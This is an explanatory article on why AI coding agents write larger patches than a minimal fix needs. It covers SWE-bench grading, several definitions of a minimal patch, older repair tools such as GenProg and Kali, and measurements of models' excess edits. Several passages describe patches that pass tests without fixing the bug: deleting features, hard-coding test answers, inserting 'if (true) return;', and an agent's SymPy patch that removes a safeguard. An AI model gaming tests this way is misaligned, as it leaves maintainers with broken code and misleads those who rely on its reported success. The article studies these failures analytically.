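# Why AI agents expand scope instead of making minimal corrective changes

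## What a minimal corrective change is

A minimal corrective change is an edit that repairs a fault in a program and does little or nothing else. Language models that write code often make larger edits. In one example from *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took a short, working Python function from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with solutions and tests, and introduced an off-by-one error in a boundary. Changing one line fixes the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests, so none of the added code is needed to pass them.

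The size of the repair varies widely between models. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases did not consistently write smaller patches than the models they replaced. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires.

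A patch is the set of lines that a change adds to a codebase and removes from it. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The oracle is the standard for judging whether a patched program is acceptable, in this case the five tests. To revert a change is to undo it and restore the previous code. Because Zhu and colleagues planted the fault themselves, they know the exact minimal fix, which is to revert the change that introduced it. In ordinary maintenance nobody knows the minimal fix in advance, and much of the disagreement about over-editing comes from this uncertainty.

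GPT-5.4 received one function and returned a new version in a single reply. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. A harness, such as GitHub's Copilot CLI or the open-source OpenCode, is the program that gives the model tools, instructions and a working copy of the code. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) describes a typical arrangement, with one tool for shell commands, one for viewing and changing files, and one for submitting the result. At each step the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, the harness returns the output, and the model chooses its next step with the whole history in its context. After the agent submits, the harness compares the working copy with the original and saves the difference as the patch, including any debugging lines the agent forgot to delete.

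### How models learn to repair code, and how SWE-bench scores them

Initial training teaches a language model to continue a text, and its developers then post-train it to be useful. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good examples. Preference training shifts it towards answers that people rate higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For coding agents, that program is usually a test suite.

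Developers often use tests to select fine-tuning examples too. Song and colleagues had two teacher models attempt each task between 3 and 12 times and discarded every failed attempt. *OriGent* (2026), a project on agents for hardware engineering, kept 8,447 attempts whose final changes passed the task's tests and the regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes recording edits, tool calls and test outcomes inside OpenCode, so that the model learns the cycle of editing, running and testing as well as the finished answer. Song's team and OriGent also dropped attempts that ran too long, but neither lists a limit on how much code an attempt could change.

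SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on agents' patches, scores them in the same spirit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) sets out the procedure. Each task comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developers' fix. It does not get the tests. One group of these, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS, fails on the old code and passes once the developers' fix is in. The PASS_TO_PASS group passes both before and after, and catches damage to unrelated functions. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Song and colleagues use the same rule as a reward:

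$$R(\hat p)=1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{u \in U} V(C',u)=|U|, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here $\hat p$ is the agent's patch, $C'$ is the codebase with the patch applied, $U$ is the set of tests, and $V(C',u)$ is 1 when test $u$ passes. The formula doesn't include the length of $\hat p$, so a one-line patch and a 60-line patch that both pass earn the same reward.

For the benchmark, 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97% as of September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. A high pass rate still helps in studying patch size because it provides thousands of working patches to the same tasks, each of which can be compared with a developer's patch.

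The tests are a more serious difficulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. One task is to fix a function in the algebra library SymPy that misses a root of an equation. Its tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues, so an agent that fixes only the reported one will fail. Fixing the other two is scope expansion relative to the request, but the tests require it.

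### Three meanings of "minimal"

Whether a patch is minimal therefore depends on the oracle and on what is being counted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) distinguishes three notions that people conflate when they talk about "small fixes".

The most obvious definition is that a patch is minimal if no acceptable patch is shorter. (Goel and colleagues count separately revertible blocks of changed lines, which they call units, instead of lines, but the idea is the same.) Proving that a patch is the shortest is hopeless on a real repository, because it requires searching through combinations of possible edits, and their number grows exponentially.

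A weaker requirement is that the patch be 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single piece makes the oracle reject the program. Checking this takes only one run of the tests per piece. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a date-reading function raises an error on empty text when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four pieces: a type check, a debugging message, the fix itself and a renamed variable. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so one of the four pieces is needed.

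A patch can also be minimal in behaviour, meaning that it changes what the program does as little as the specification allows. This is perhaps closest to what a cautious maintainer has in mind. Applying this definition requires a specification, and few projects have one beyond their tests.

An invented example shows how these can pick different patches. Suppose a shop's software reads prices like this:

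```python
def read_price(text):
    return float(text)
```

A user reports that the price "1,200" crashes the program. The test suite has an old test, which checks that "3.50" gives 3.5, and a new one, which checks that "1,200" gives 1200. All the patches below pass both tests.

| Patch | Lines changed | Removable piece? | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip commas: delete every comma before converting | 1 | No | "1,5" used to cause an error and now gives 15 |
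| Check grouping: delete commas only where they mark off groups of three digits | 3 | No | Other correctly grouped prices, such as "35,000", now work |
| New parser: add a 25-line helper that also accepts currency signs, and call it from the function | 26 | No | "$12", "$1,200" and many other inputs that used to cause an error now work |

The patch that strips commas is the smallest by line count, but the longer grouping check changes less behaviour. The difference is serious for a shop that receives prices from a country where "1,5" means one and a half, because stripping the comma gives 15, and a price ten times too high is harder to notice than a crash. Every patch in the table passes the removal test, including the 26-line parser, because the new test fails if either the helper or the call to it is removed.

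The shortest acceptable patch is always 1-minimal, because removing an unnecessary piece would produce a shorter patch that still passed. A 1-minimal patch is not always the shortest, as the parser example shows. A patch with the least possible effect on behaviour may still contain removable pieces, such as a variable renaming, which doesn't change what the program does.

Behaviour is also the worst measure when tests are used in place of the specification. The patch that passes these two tests with the least change in behaviour returns 1200 when the text is exactly "1,200" and handles every other input as before. No maintainer should accept such a patch, which researchers in automated program repair call overfitting.

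The removal test has its own weakness because its result depends on how big a "piece" is. Goel and colleagues treat a contiguous block of changed lines as one piece, and merge blocks with no more than one unchanged line between them. If a rewrite like GPT-5.4's forms an unbroken block, undoing the block brings the bug back, so all of it counts as needed. Zhu and colleagues' method, which compares the rewrite with the known one-line fix, would count nearly all of it as excess, and neither result would be an error.

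### Four responses to a fault

In the examples so far, the code was assumed to need editing. But an agent given a bug report can leave the code alone, revert an earlier change, edit the faulty lines, or build something around them, and expanding scope means something different in each case.

When the fault no longer exists, or never did, the right change to the code is none. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) presents 200 such tasks, built from stale reports of issues that had already been resolved. Any edit to the working code in these tasks expands the scope, however small it is, though agents are not penalized for adding tests or documentation. Agents can also change too little. When told to reproduce the issue before patching, some left the code alone even though the issue was only partly fixed.

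Reverting a recent change is a suitable fix when that change introduced the fault and nothing else depends on it yet. If last week's edit to `read_price` removed the code for handling commas, undoing the edit restores behavior that already worked, and a reviewer has almost nothing new to read. An agent expands the scope if it keeps the bad change and writes new code to compensate for it, or if it also undoes unrelated work. Reverting requires knowing what changed. Song and colleagues disable `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's history, in their training environments because an agent could use them to look up the official solution. This precaution is sensible, but an agent trained this way probably gets little practice in tracing a fault to the change that caused it.

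A local edit changes the lines that contain the fault. The off-by-one bug needs this kind of edit, and anything in the patch beyond the correction, such as input checks, new names or a reorganised calculation, is expansion. Expansion is easiest to measure in this case because the patch can be compared with a short reference fix.

Building around the fault means leaving the faulty code in place and adding a wrapper, a fallback or a second implementation next to it. This is sometimes justified, such as when the fault lies in a library that the agent cannot edit or when other programs rely on the faulty behaviour. If a local edit would have worked, the workaround expands the scope of the change and leaves the maintainers to look after both the fault and the code that hides it.

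A bug report does not always make clear which change is right. OpenAI's 2024 announcement describes a bug report for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a function that ignored its `copy` argument. An agent might reasonably make the function obey the argument. The project's developers instead retired the argument and added a warning, and the tests pass only if the agent's warning matches theirs word for word.

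### Needed, wanted or neither

The extra work in a patch that looks too large may be needed, wanted or neither. A piece of code is needed, in the narrow sense that a machine can check, if the oracle rejects the program without it. It is wanted if the program's maintainers would choose to keep it. Tests that an agent writes alongside its fix can be wanted without being needed. SWE-bench's grading resets the test files, so these tests cannot affect the score, but a reviewer may be glad to have them. Goel and colleagues estimate that a third of the code pieces in developers' own patches are also not needed to pass the benchmark's tests.

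Passing the tests does not make a patch acceptable to maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review agents' patches along with the developers' originals. The maintainers would not have merged many of the agents' test-passing pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes that await a maintainer's approval.

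GPT-5.4's extra lines aren't needed to pass the five tests, the only oracle available, but some users might still want them. Checks for missing values could be worth having if the function will handle messy data, and the prompt gives no information about whether it will. The prompt is also ambiguous because Zhu and colleagues asked the models to "Fix and complete my function", and a model could take "complete" as a request for more than the missing correction.

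## What program repair learned about small patches and passing tests

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. Its researchers ran into the gap between passing the tests and being right years before coding agents existed, and several of their tools aim for small patches by design. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair*, present the task as a search with a limit. The tool receives a faulty program $P$ and a specification $S$ that $P$ violates, and it looks for a program $P'$ such that

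$$P' \text{ satisfies } S \quad \text{and} \quad \text{distance}(P, P') \le \epsilon$$

If the limit $\epsilon$ is 0, the tool cannot edit the program and can only check whether it is already correct. If $\epsilon$ is infinite, the tool can throw the program away and write another. The reason for a low limit is the "competent programmer hypothesis", which assumes that experienced programmers write almost correct programs, so small changes will fix most bugs. The specification is usually a test suite.

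### Locate, mutate, test, shrink

Many early repair tools generate large numbers of candidate patches and run the tests on each, an approach called generate-and-validate. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) is the standard example. It takes a C program, one test that triggers the bug, and a handful of tests the program already passes.

GenProg first looks for the fault by recording which statements each test executes. A statement gets a weight of 1 if only the failing test executes it, and a weight of 0.01 or 0, depending on the setting, if a passing test executes it too. GenProg never modifies statements that the failing test does not execute.

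GenProg then mutates the program by picking a statement, with probability proportional to its weight, and deleting it, inserting another statement after it, or swapping it with another. The inserted code always comes from elsewhere in the same program, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it in another. GenProg keeps a population of 40 variants and also makes new ones by joining the first part of one variant to the second part of another.

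Each variant receives a score from the tests:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 \times (\text{old tests still passed}) + 10 \times (\text{bug-revealing tests now passed})$$

A variant that doesn't compile scores zero. The search builds each new generation from the higher-scoring variants and ends when a variant passes every test or the generation limit is reached.

GenProg's random mutations leave behind dead code and irrelevant edits, and its first successful repair typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the program needs. GenProg therefore lists the differences from the original program and discards those it can remove without making a test fail. Across 16 programs, the reduced patches averaged 5.1 lines.

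One of the 16 was nullhttpd, a small web server that did not check the length a request declared. An attacker could declare a negative length and overwrite the server's memory. GenProg's five-line repair sends these requests through an existing function that checks the length. The developers had instead added a check to the faulty function. In openldap, a directory server, GenProg removed a loop that contained a faulty check, so the server could handle only 127 values of a certain tag. Le Goues and colleagues considered this acceptable because the server uses about 30.

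### Removing pieces one at a time

GenProg's last step uses delta debugging, an algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to cut down inputs that crash a program (*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, 2002). A manuscript version, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. The algorithm reduced the page to the one line responsible. To shrink a patch, GenProg applies the algorithm to edits instead of lines of input, removing edits only if all tests still pass.

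The definition of 1-minimality comes from the same manuscript. Even confirming that no smaller subset of an $n$-piece result would work takes $2^n - 2$ tests, which is over a million for 20 pieces, so delta debugging settles for a 1-minimal result. It reaches one as follows:

1. Split the edits into two halves and test each half alone. If one half passes all the tests, keep it and start again from there.
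2. Otherwise leave out each part in turn and test the rest. If the rest passes, keep it and continue.
3. If nothing passes, split the edits into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single edit and none can go.

Undoing each piece of the full patch in turn, and putting it back before trying the next, looks like the same procedure but can give a different answer. In this invented example, a function crashed on an empty list and a patch has protected it twice:

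```python
def average(values):
    if not values:                      # piece A: two added lines
        return 0
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total / max(len(values), 1)  # piece B: was len(values)
```

The new test checks that the average of an empty list is 0.

| Pieces in the patch | New test | One-at-a-time reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Passes | The full patch works |
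| B only | Passes | A is unneeded |
| A only | Passes | B is unneeded |
| Neither | Fails | Not tried |

The program needs either A or B, since undoing both brings the crash back, but a test that undoes one piece at a time classifies both as unneeded. Delta debugging avoids this mistake because it doesn't restore what it has removed. Once the tests pass with A alone, it drops B permanently and stops with A. Necessity precision, the share of a patch's pieces that can't be removed on their own without causing a failure, would be zero for the full patch and 100% for the shortened one, even though both give the same results for every list of numbers.

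Edits that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose a fix consists of two edits, F1 and F2, and the patch also renames a function, with one edit at the definition (R1) and one at the only call (R2). Undoing R1 or R2 alone breaks the program, so both look necessary, even though the patch would work without the renaming. If the edits come in the order F1, R1, F2, R2, delta debugging also fails to remove the renaming. Neither half works, no single edit works, and leaving out any one edit breaks a test. The algorithm therefore returns all four edits, a 1-minimal patch twice as long as necessary. If F1 and F2 had come first, it would have found the two-edit fix at the first step.

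Shrinking a patch also has a more basic limit, because it keeps only the changes needed to pass the tests. If a mutation happened to add a sensible safeguard for a case that no test covers, GenProg's last step would delete it along with the useless changes.

### Looking for the simplest repair from the start

Delta debugging can only remove edits from the patch it receives, so if that patch works around the fault in an awkward place, the shortened version will too. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), in *DirectFix*, observed that the choice of where to edit largely determines how simple a repair can be, and that GenProg and similar tools choose the place before they know what repair it will require. In one of their examples, a condition reads `x > y` but should read `x >= y`. Changing the operator is enough to fix it, but GenProg, which copies existing code, can instead add a new branch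 for the case where the two are equal, with a duplicate of the statements that follow.

DirectFix chooses the place and the repair together, by turning the program into a logic problem. Take this function from Mechtaev and colleagues, in which the condition should again be `x >= y`:

```python
def foo(x, y):
    if x > y:
        y = y + 1
    else:
        y = y - 1
    return y + 2
```

In this example, originally written in C, a test requires `foo(0, 0)` to return 3, but the function returns 1. DirectFix writes the function as a formula relating its inputs to its output, then adds the test as a condition. Because the function fails the test, no assignment of values can satisfy both the formula and the condition. DirectFix then loosens the formula by treating each expression as a small circuit, so that a solver can disconnect and replace parts such as `x`, `y` and `>`.

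The solver must satisfy the new formula's hard clauses, which encode the test and the rules of arithmetic and comparison. The soft clauses favour connections already in the program, and the solver satisfies as many of these clauses as it can. The solution is therefore the repair that passes the test while removing the fewest existing connections. This kind of problem is called partial maximum satisfiability.

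Mechtaev and colleagues tried DirectFix on 98 faulty versions of small benchmark programs and 9 real bugs from GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands. It found a repair for 59% of them, and 56% of those repairs were equivalent to the true fix. That share is more than three times that of SemFix, an earlier tool that analyzes programs in a similar way but ignores simplicity. DirectFix's repairs also broke fewer of the tests that neither tool had used during repair.

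There isn't always a single simplest repair, however. In the function above, changing `y - 1` to `y + 1` also replaces just one operator and makes `foo(0, 0)` return 3. The `>=` repair changes the result only when `x` equals `y`, while the `y + 1` repair changes it whenever `x` is less than or equal to `y`, so `foo(0, 5)` would go from 6 to 8.

D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh (2016), in *Qlose*, take up this problem: the smallest change to a program's text can still alter its behaviour a great deal. Qlose measures two kinds of distance between the faulty program and a candidate. Syntactic distance counts edits. Semantic distance counts changes in what the program does when it runs on a given set of tests. The best repair is then the correct program that minimises an objective combining such distances. Writing $d_{text}$ and $d_{run}$ for the two, a simple objective of this kind would be

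$$\min_{P'} \; a\, d_{text}(P,P') + b\, d_{run}(P,P') \quad \text{subject to } P' \text{ passing the tests}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much each matters. With $b$ at zero, the tool looks for the smallest edit. As $b$ grows, it will accept a longer edit, such as a guard that confines the change to the faulty case, in exchange for leaving more of the program's behaviour alone.

The semantic distance reflects only the runs used to compute it. If no test has `x` below `y`, the distance will not include the change to `foo(0, 5)`. Minimising change in behaviour and checking that a patch is correct therefore both need a good supply of inputs.

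### Patches that passed and were wrong

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. A plausible patch is overfitting if it fails to fix the bug in general or breaks something else. Early papers mostly counted plausible patches. GenProg was reported to repair 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, and a tool called AE was reported to repair 54 of the same bugs. RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's genetic search with random search, was reported to repair 24 out of 24.

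Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran those patches and found that only 110 of the 414 reported GenProg patches were plausible, meaning that they actually passed the tests. Many of the original test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not whether its output was correct. The setup for PHP, a programming language, was worse because the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the script too, and GenProg would count the result as a success.

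Qi and colleagues then examined what the plausible patches did. Almost all had the same effect as a single deletion or a single inserted command to return or exit early. To see how far removing functionality alone would go, they built Kali, a tool that can only remove a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return. Kali tries these changes in a fixed order at the 500 most suspicious statements and accepts a patch that passes the tests.

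| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | Removes functionality by design |

Kali did as well as the tools with more elaborate searches. Deletion passes the tests so often because the test that exposes a bug in a feature is commonly the only test that uses the feature, so removing the feature removes the failure. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, an image library, the bug was a badly written check for numbers too large for the program to store. The patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code.

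Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, so a tool that could never do it would miss some correct repairs. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a PHP bug in a function that compares parts of strings. Kali's patch for it has the same effect as the developers' fix, which removes an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues also found benchmark bugs whose "corrected" program was an earlier version, so the reference fix amounts to a revert.

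Better tests, the obvious remedy, eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) offers an explanation. The correct patches that two later tools, SPR and Prophet, found for these bugs lie outside the range of edits that GenProg, RSRepair and AE can make, so more tests could not have led those three tools to them.

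Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun's *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015) studied the same question on small student-written programs. GenProg and RSRepair generated patches using one set of tests, and the researchers checked those patches with a second set that the tools could not use. The experiment covered 998 bugs, according to the summary in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). Overfitting patches often broke functions that the first set tested poorly, and test suites with higher coverage led to better patches. The tools were also less likely to find any repair for programs that failed more of the first set. The benefit from coverage seems to contradict the GenProg reruns, but the tools may be able to generate a correct patch more often for small programs, and better tests can then help select it.

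Repair tools outside the GenProg family also produced overfitting patches. In 2018, Le and colleagues measured overfitting on two collections of small C programs, IntroClass and CodeFlaws, and found it in 73% to 81% of the patches, according to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019). SPR, released in 2015, could make many more kinds of edit than GenProg, but Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2016) found in *Angelix* that it still deleted functionality in many of its plausible repairs.

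Researchers who report such figures must decide which patches are correct. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) distinguishes two methods. The people who built a tool can judge its patches by hand, or a test generator can produce new tests that the tool did not use. Hand judgement is unreliable. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which three tools produced the same patch, which the first tool's team labelled correct, the second's overfitting and the third's unknown. A separate panel called it overfitting, but after more discussion with two of the teams, everyone agreed it was correct. When Ye and colleagues generated tests from the developers' fixes, those tests caught 72% of the patches that analysts had labelled overfitting. They also exposed 10 patches that researchers had wrongly labelled correct.

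### Do smaller patches generalise better?

Mechtaev and colleagues favour small patches on the hypothesis that a simple repair is less likely than a complex one to disturb behaviour that was already right. Small patches also make sense if programmers are mostly competent, because the correct program should then be close to the faulty one. Maintainers can also read a short patch properly before they accept it.

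A preference for short patches also favours general fixes over ones that cheat by hard-coding answers to the tests. In one DirectFix example, a function that searches a string for a character stops one position too early. The correct fix changes `<` to `<=`, but a repair can also pass the tests by returning "found" whenever the character is `?` or `!`, the characters the tests look for. The hard-coded repair gets longer with every new character in the tests, while the correct fix stays the same length.

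That reasoning assumes a fair number of varied tests. When only one test exercises a feature, disabling the feature is about as short as a patch can be. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, show a case from JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts. Its `draw` method raised an error when a chart had no data. jKali, a version of Kali for Java, added one line at the top of the method:

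```java
if (true) return;
```

The library now draws nothing, but the tests still pass because they check only that `draw` raises no error. The patch is 1-minimal, and ranking candidates by length would put it ahead of any careful fix that needed two lines. Training that penalizes a coding agent for each line it edits, a remedy discussed later, would risk favoring such patches wherever the tests are weak.

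jKali's line is a small change to the program's text but a very large change to its behaviour, so a tool that minimised behavioural change, in the spirit of Qlose, would reject it. This partly defends small patches, but Xiong and colleagues cite a study that tried something similar. Yu and colleagues filtered patches by how little they changed the program's behaviour on newly generated tests, and the filter did not raise the share of correct patches.

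In Xiong and colleagues' method, a correct patch should leave behaviour nearly unchanged on inputs that already worked and change it on inputs that triggered the bug. Penalising all change alike would penalise the repair itself. Their tool records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. It also generates new inputs and guesses whether each one triggers the bug by comparing its execution with those of the known passing and failing tests. It then rejects patches that alter the apparently healthy runs too much or the faulty runs too little. In the chart library example, a test that used to draw something now skips the drawing code, which reveals that the patch is wrong. On 139 patches from five repair tools, the method blocked 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. It did better than ranking patches by syntactic or semantic distance.

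DirectFix's results still count in favour of small patches, though less than its comparison with SemFix suggests. Unlike SemFix, DirectFix can change several lines at once, so some of its advantage may come from having more repairs to choose from. And 44% of DirectFix's repairs were not equivalent to the true fix, even though the tool had looked for the simplest repair. Le, Chu and colleagues (2017) reached a similar view of Angelix, a repair tool that also preserves as much of the original program's structure as it can. In their view, this may not be enough to prevent overfitting.

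Information from outside the test suite has helped more. Prophet used a large collection of human fixes to learn what successful patches tend to look like, then ranked its candidates accordingly. Qi and colleagues report that it produced correct patches for 14 of the benchmark bugs, compared with 2 for GenProg. Human patches often involve complex modifications, as Mechtaev, Gao and colleagues (2017) point out, which counts against the idea that shorter is better.

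Tan and colleagues (2016) defined "anti-patterns", which describe the form of typical wrong patches so that a tool can refuse to produce them. Some of these rules forbid certain deletions. The rules need no extra tests, because a tool can check them against the patch's code alone. However, a rule against a deletion will sometimes block a correct one, such as Kali's fix for the PHP string function.

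More recently, in *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell correct patches from overfitting ones. They report 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 patches for Java programs. About one in nine of the model's judgments was wrong, so it is accurate enough for sorting candidate patches but not for accepting one without reading it.

### How coding agents' patches behave on untested inputs

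GenProg searched for patches using the same tests that would judge them, but a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified never sees the grading tests. It cannot fit its patch to them as Kali does, so the overfitting rates of these older tools may not apply to coding agents.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked the patches of three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which then resolved between 53% and 62% of the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers modified when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files, 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed.

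They then looked for differences that no existing test covered. Their tool, PatchDiff, traces which functions lead to the changed code and gives these to a language model along with the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The model is prompted to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. PatchDiff runs each such test 20 times under both patches to filter out results that vary by chance. It found at least one difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. The true rate could be higher, because the model was GPT-4o mini, which is weak by present standards, and a stronger model would probably find differences that it missed.

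A patch that differs from the developers' patch may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 certainly correct. They could not judge the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the behaviour. In one case, the plotting library matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure held a reference to the window it appeared in. An agent's patch drops the reference when the figure is loaded again, while the developers' patch keeps it available, and the issue does not specify which behaviour is correct.

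Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, based on the 22 definite errors and the failures in the full test suites. That is far below the rates for the older tools. In Qi and colleagues' study, 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were wrong.

The errors also take a different form. Wang and colleagues sorted the 77 patches by what caused the difference in behaviour:

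| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change, but in ways that behave differently | 36 |
| The agent's patch changes behaviour that the developers' patch leaves alone | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 |
| The agent's patch omits a change that the developers made | 4 |

Extra changes outnumber omissions by about five to one. Of the 21 patches with extra changes, 13 handle additional situations, with special cases or safety checks much like those GPT-5.4 added around its off-by-one fix. The other 8 change the program's logic somewhere the developers did not. In the web framework Django, for instance, an agent correctly fixed a bug by making the removal of a dictionary key safe, but its patch also repeated a neighbouring line, which put duplicate items in a list.

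A patch can add code and still have the failure that Kali made famous. The algebra library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also wrongly rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever that setting is on. Ordinary points now work, but so do points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should still reject. The developers instead corrected the check. The agent's patch adds lines, but its effect is to remove a safeguard, as the libtiff patches did.

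It is harder to say whether extra changes make a patch more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute 8 of the 22 definite errors to extra changes. If all 8 are among the 21 patches with extra changes, 38% of those patches are wrong, compared with 25% of the other 56. With so few patches, that difference could easily be due to chance. The sample also contains only patches that behaved differently from the developers' version, so it leaves out every patch whose extra code made no detectable difference to the program's behavior.

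## How much unneeded code agents write

Extra changes far outnumbered omissions in the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, but the sample was too selective to show how much unneeded code models write in general. To measure that, researchers have to compare each patch with a reference. They can use the known fix if the bug was planted, but for a bug in a real project they have to use the developers' patch or the project's tests. That choice largely determines whether agents appear to write a lot of unneeded code or about as little as people do.

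### Small bugs with a known fix

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark by damaging working code. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench and made one or two small changes to each reference solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or turning `max` into `min`. They kept a damaged program only if it failed the problem's tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the fixes change a single token (a unit of Python code such as a name, operator or bracket), and none changes more than two lines.

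Their main measure is excess edit distance. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. If $C$ is the damaged function, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's repair, then

$$d(X,Y)=\frac{\text{token edits between } X \text{ and } Y}{\max(|X|,|Y|)}, \qquad E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

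Suppose the damaged function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same fix but also adds a 40-token input check, it makes 41 edits and the function grows to 140 tokens. The distance is then 41/140, or 0.293, and the excess is 0.283. An excess of zero means the model changed exactly as much as the known fix. Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting, and average the measure over repairs that pass the tests.

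They also report added cognitive complexity, which measures how much more branching and nesting the model's version has than the known repair. The table shows some of their results with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
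| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

The average excess across all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 0.195, which is like adding about 25 unneeded tokens in the 100-token example. The five combinations with the largest excess all used OpenAI models and passed between 71% and 77% of the tasks, compared with an average of 81.5% overall. Rewriting working code may have broken some of it, or these models may be both worse at finding the bug and more inclined to rewrite.

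Individual repairs varied widely around these averages. On a larger set of 2,000 damaged programs, five models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third of these changed no more than the known fix, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more, so wholesale rewrites were rare. The models repaired 87% of errors in slices, which select part of a list, but these repairs had the largest average excess, at 0.353.

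A large edit distance might only mean that the model found a different, equally good fix. To check, Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs without naming the models. Where most of the developers had a preference, they found the patch with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. One annotator also audited 100 repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes that the measure had wrongly flagged, and 4 were unclear.

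### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair can belong to several categories.

| Kind of excess | Share of the 530 | Example of a repair that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct a check for numeric data. It added handling for JSON, lists and single values, a check for infinite numbers, and new plot labels. |
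| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops. |
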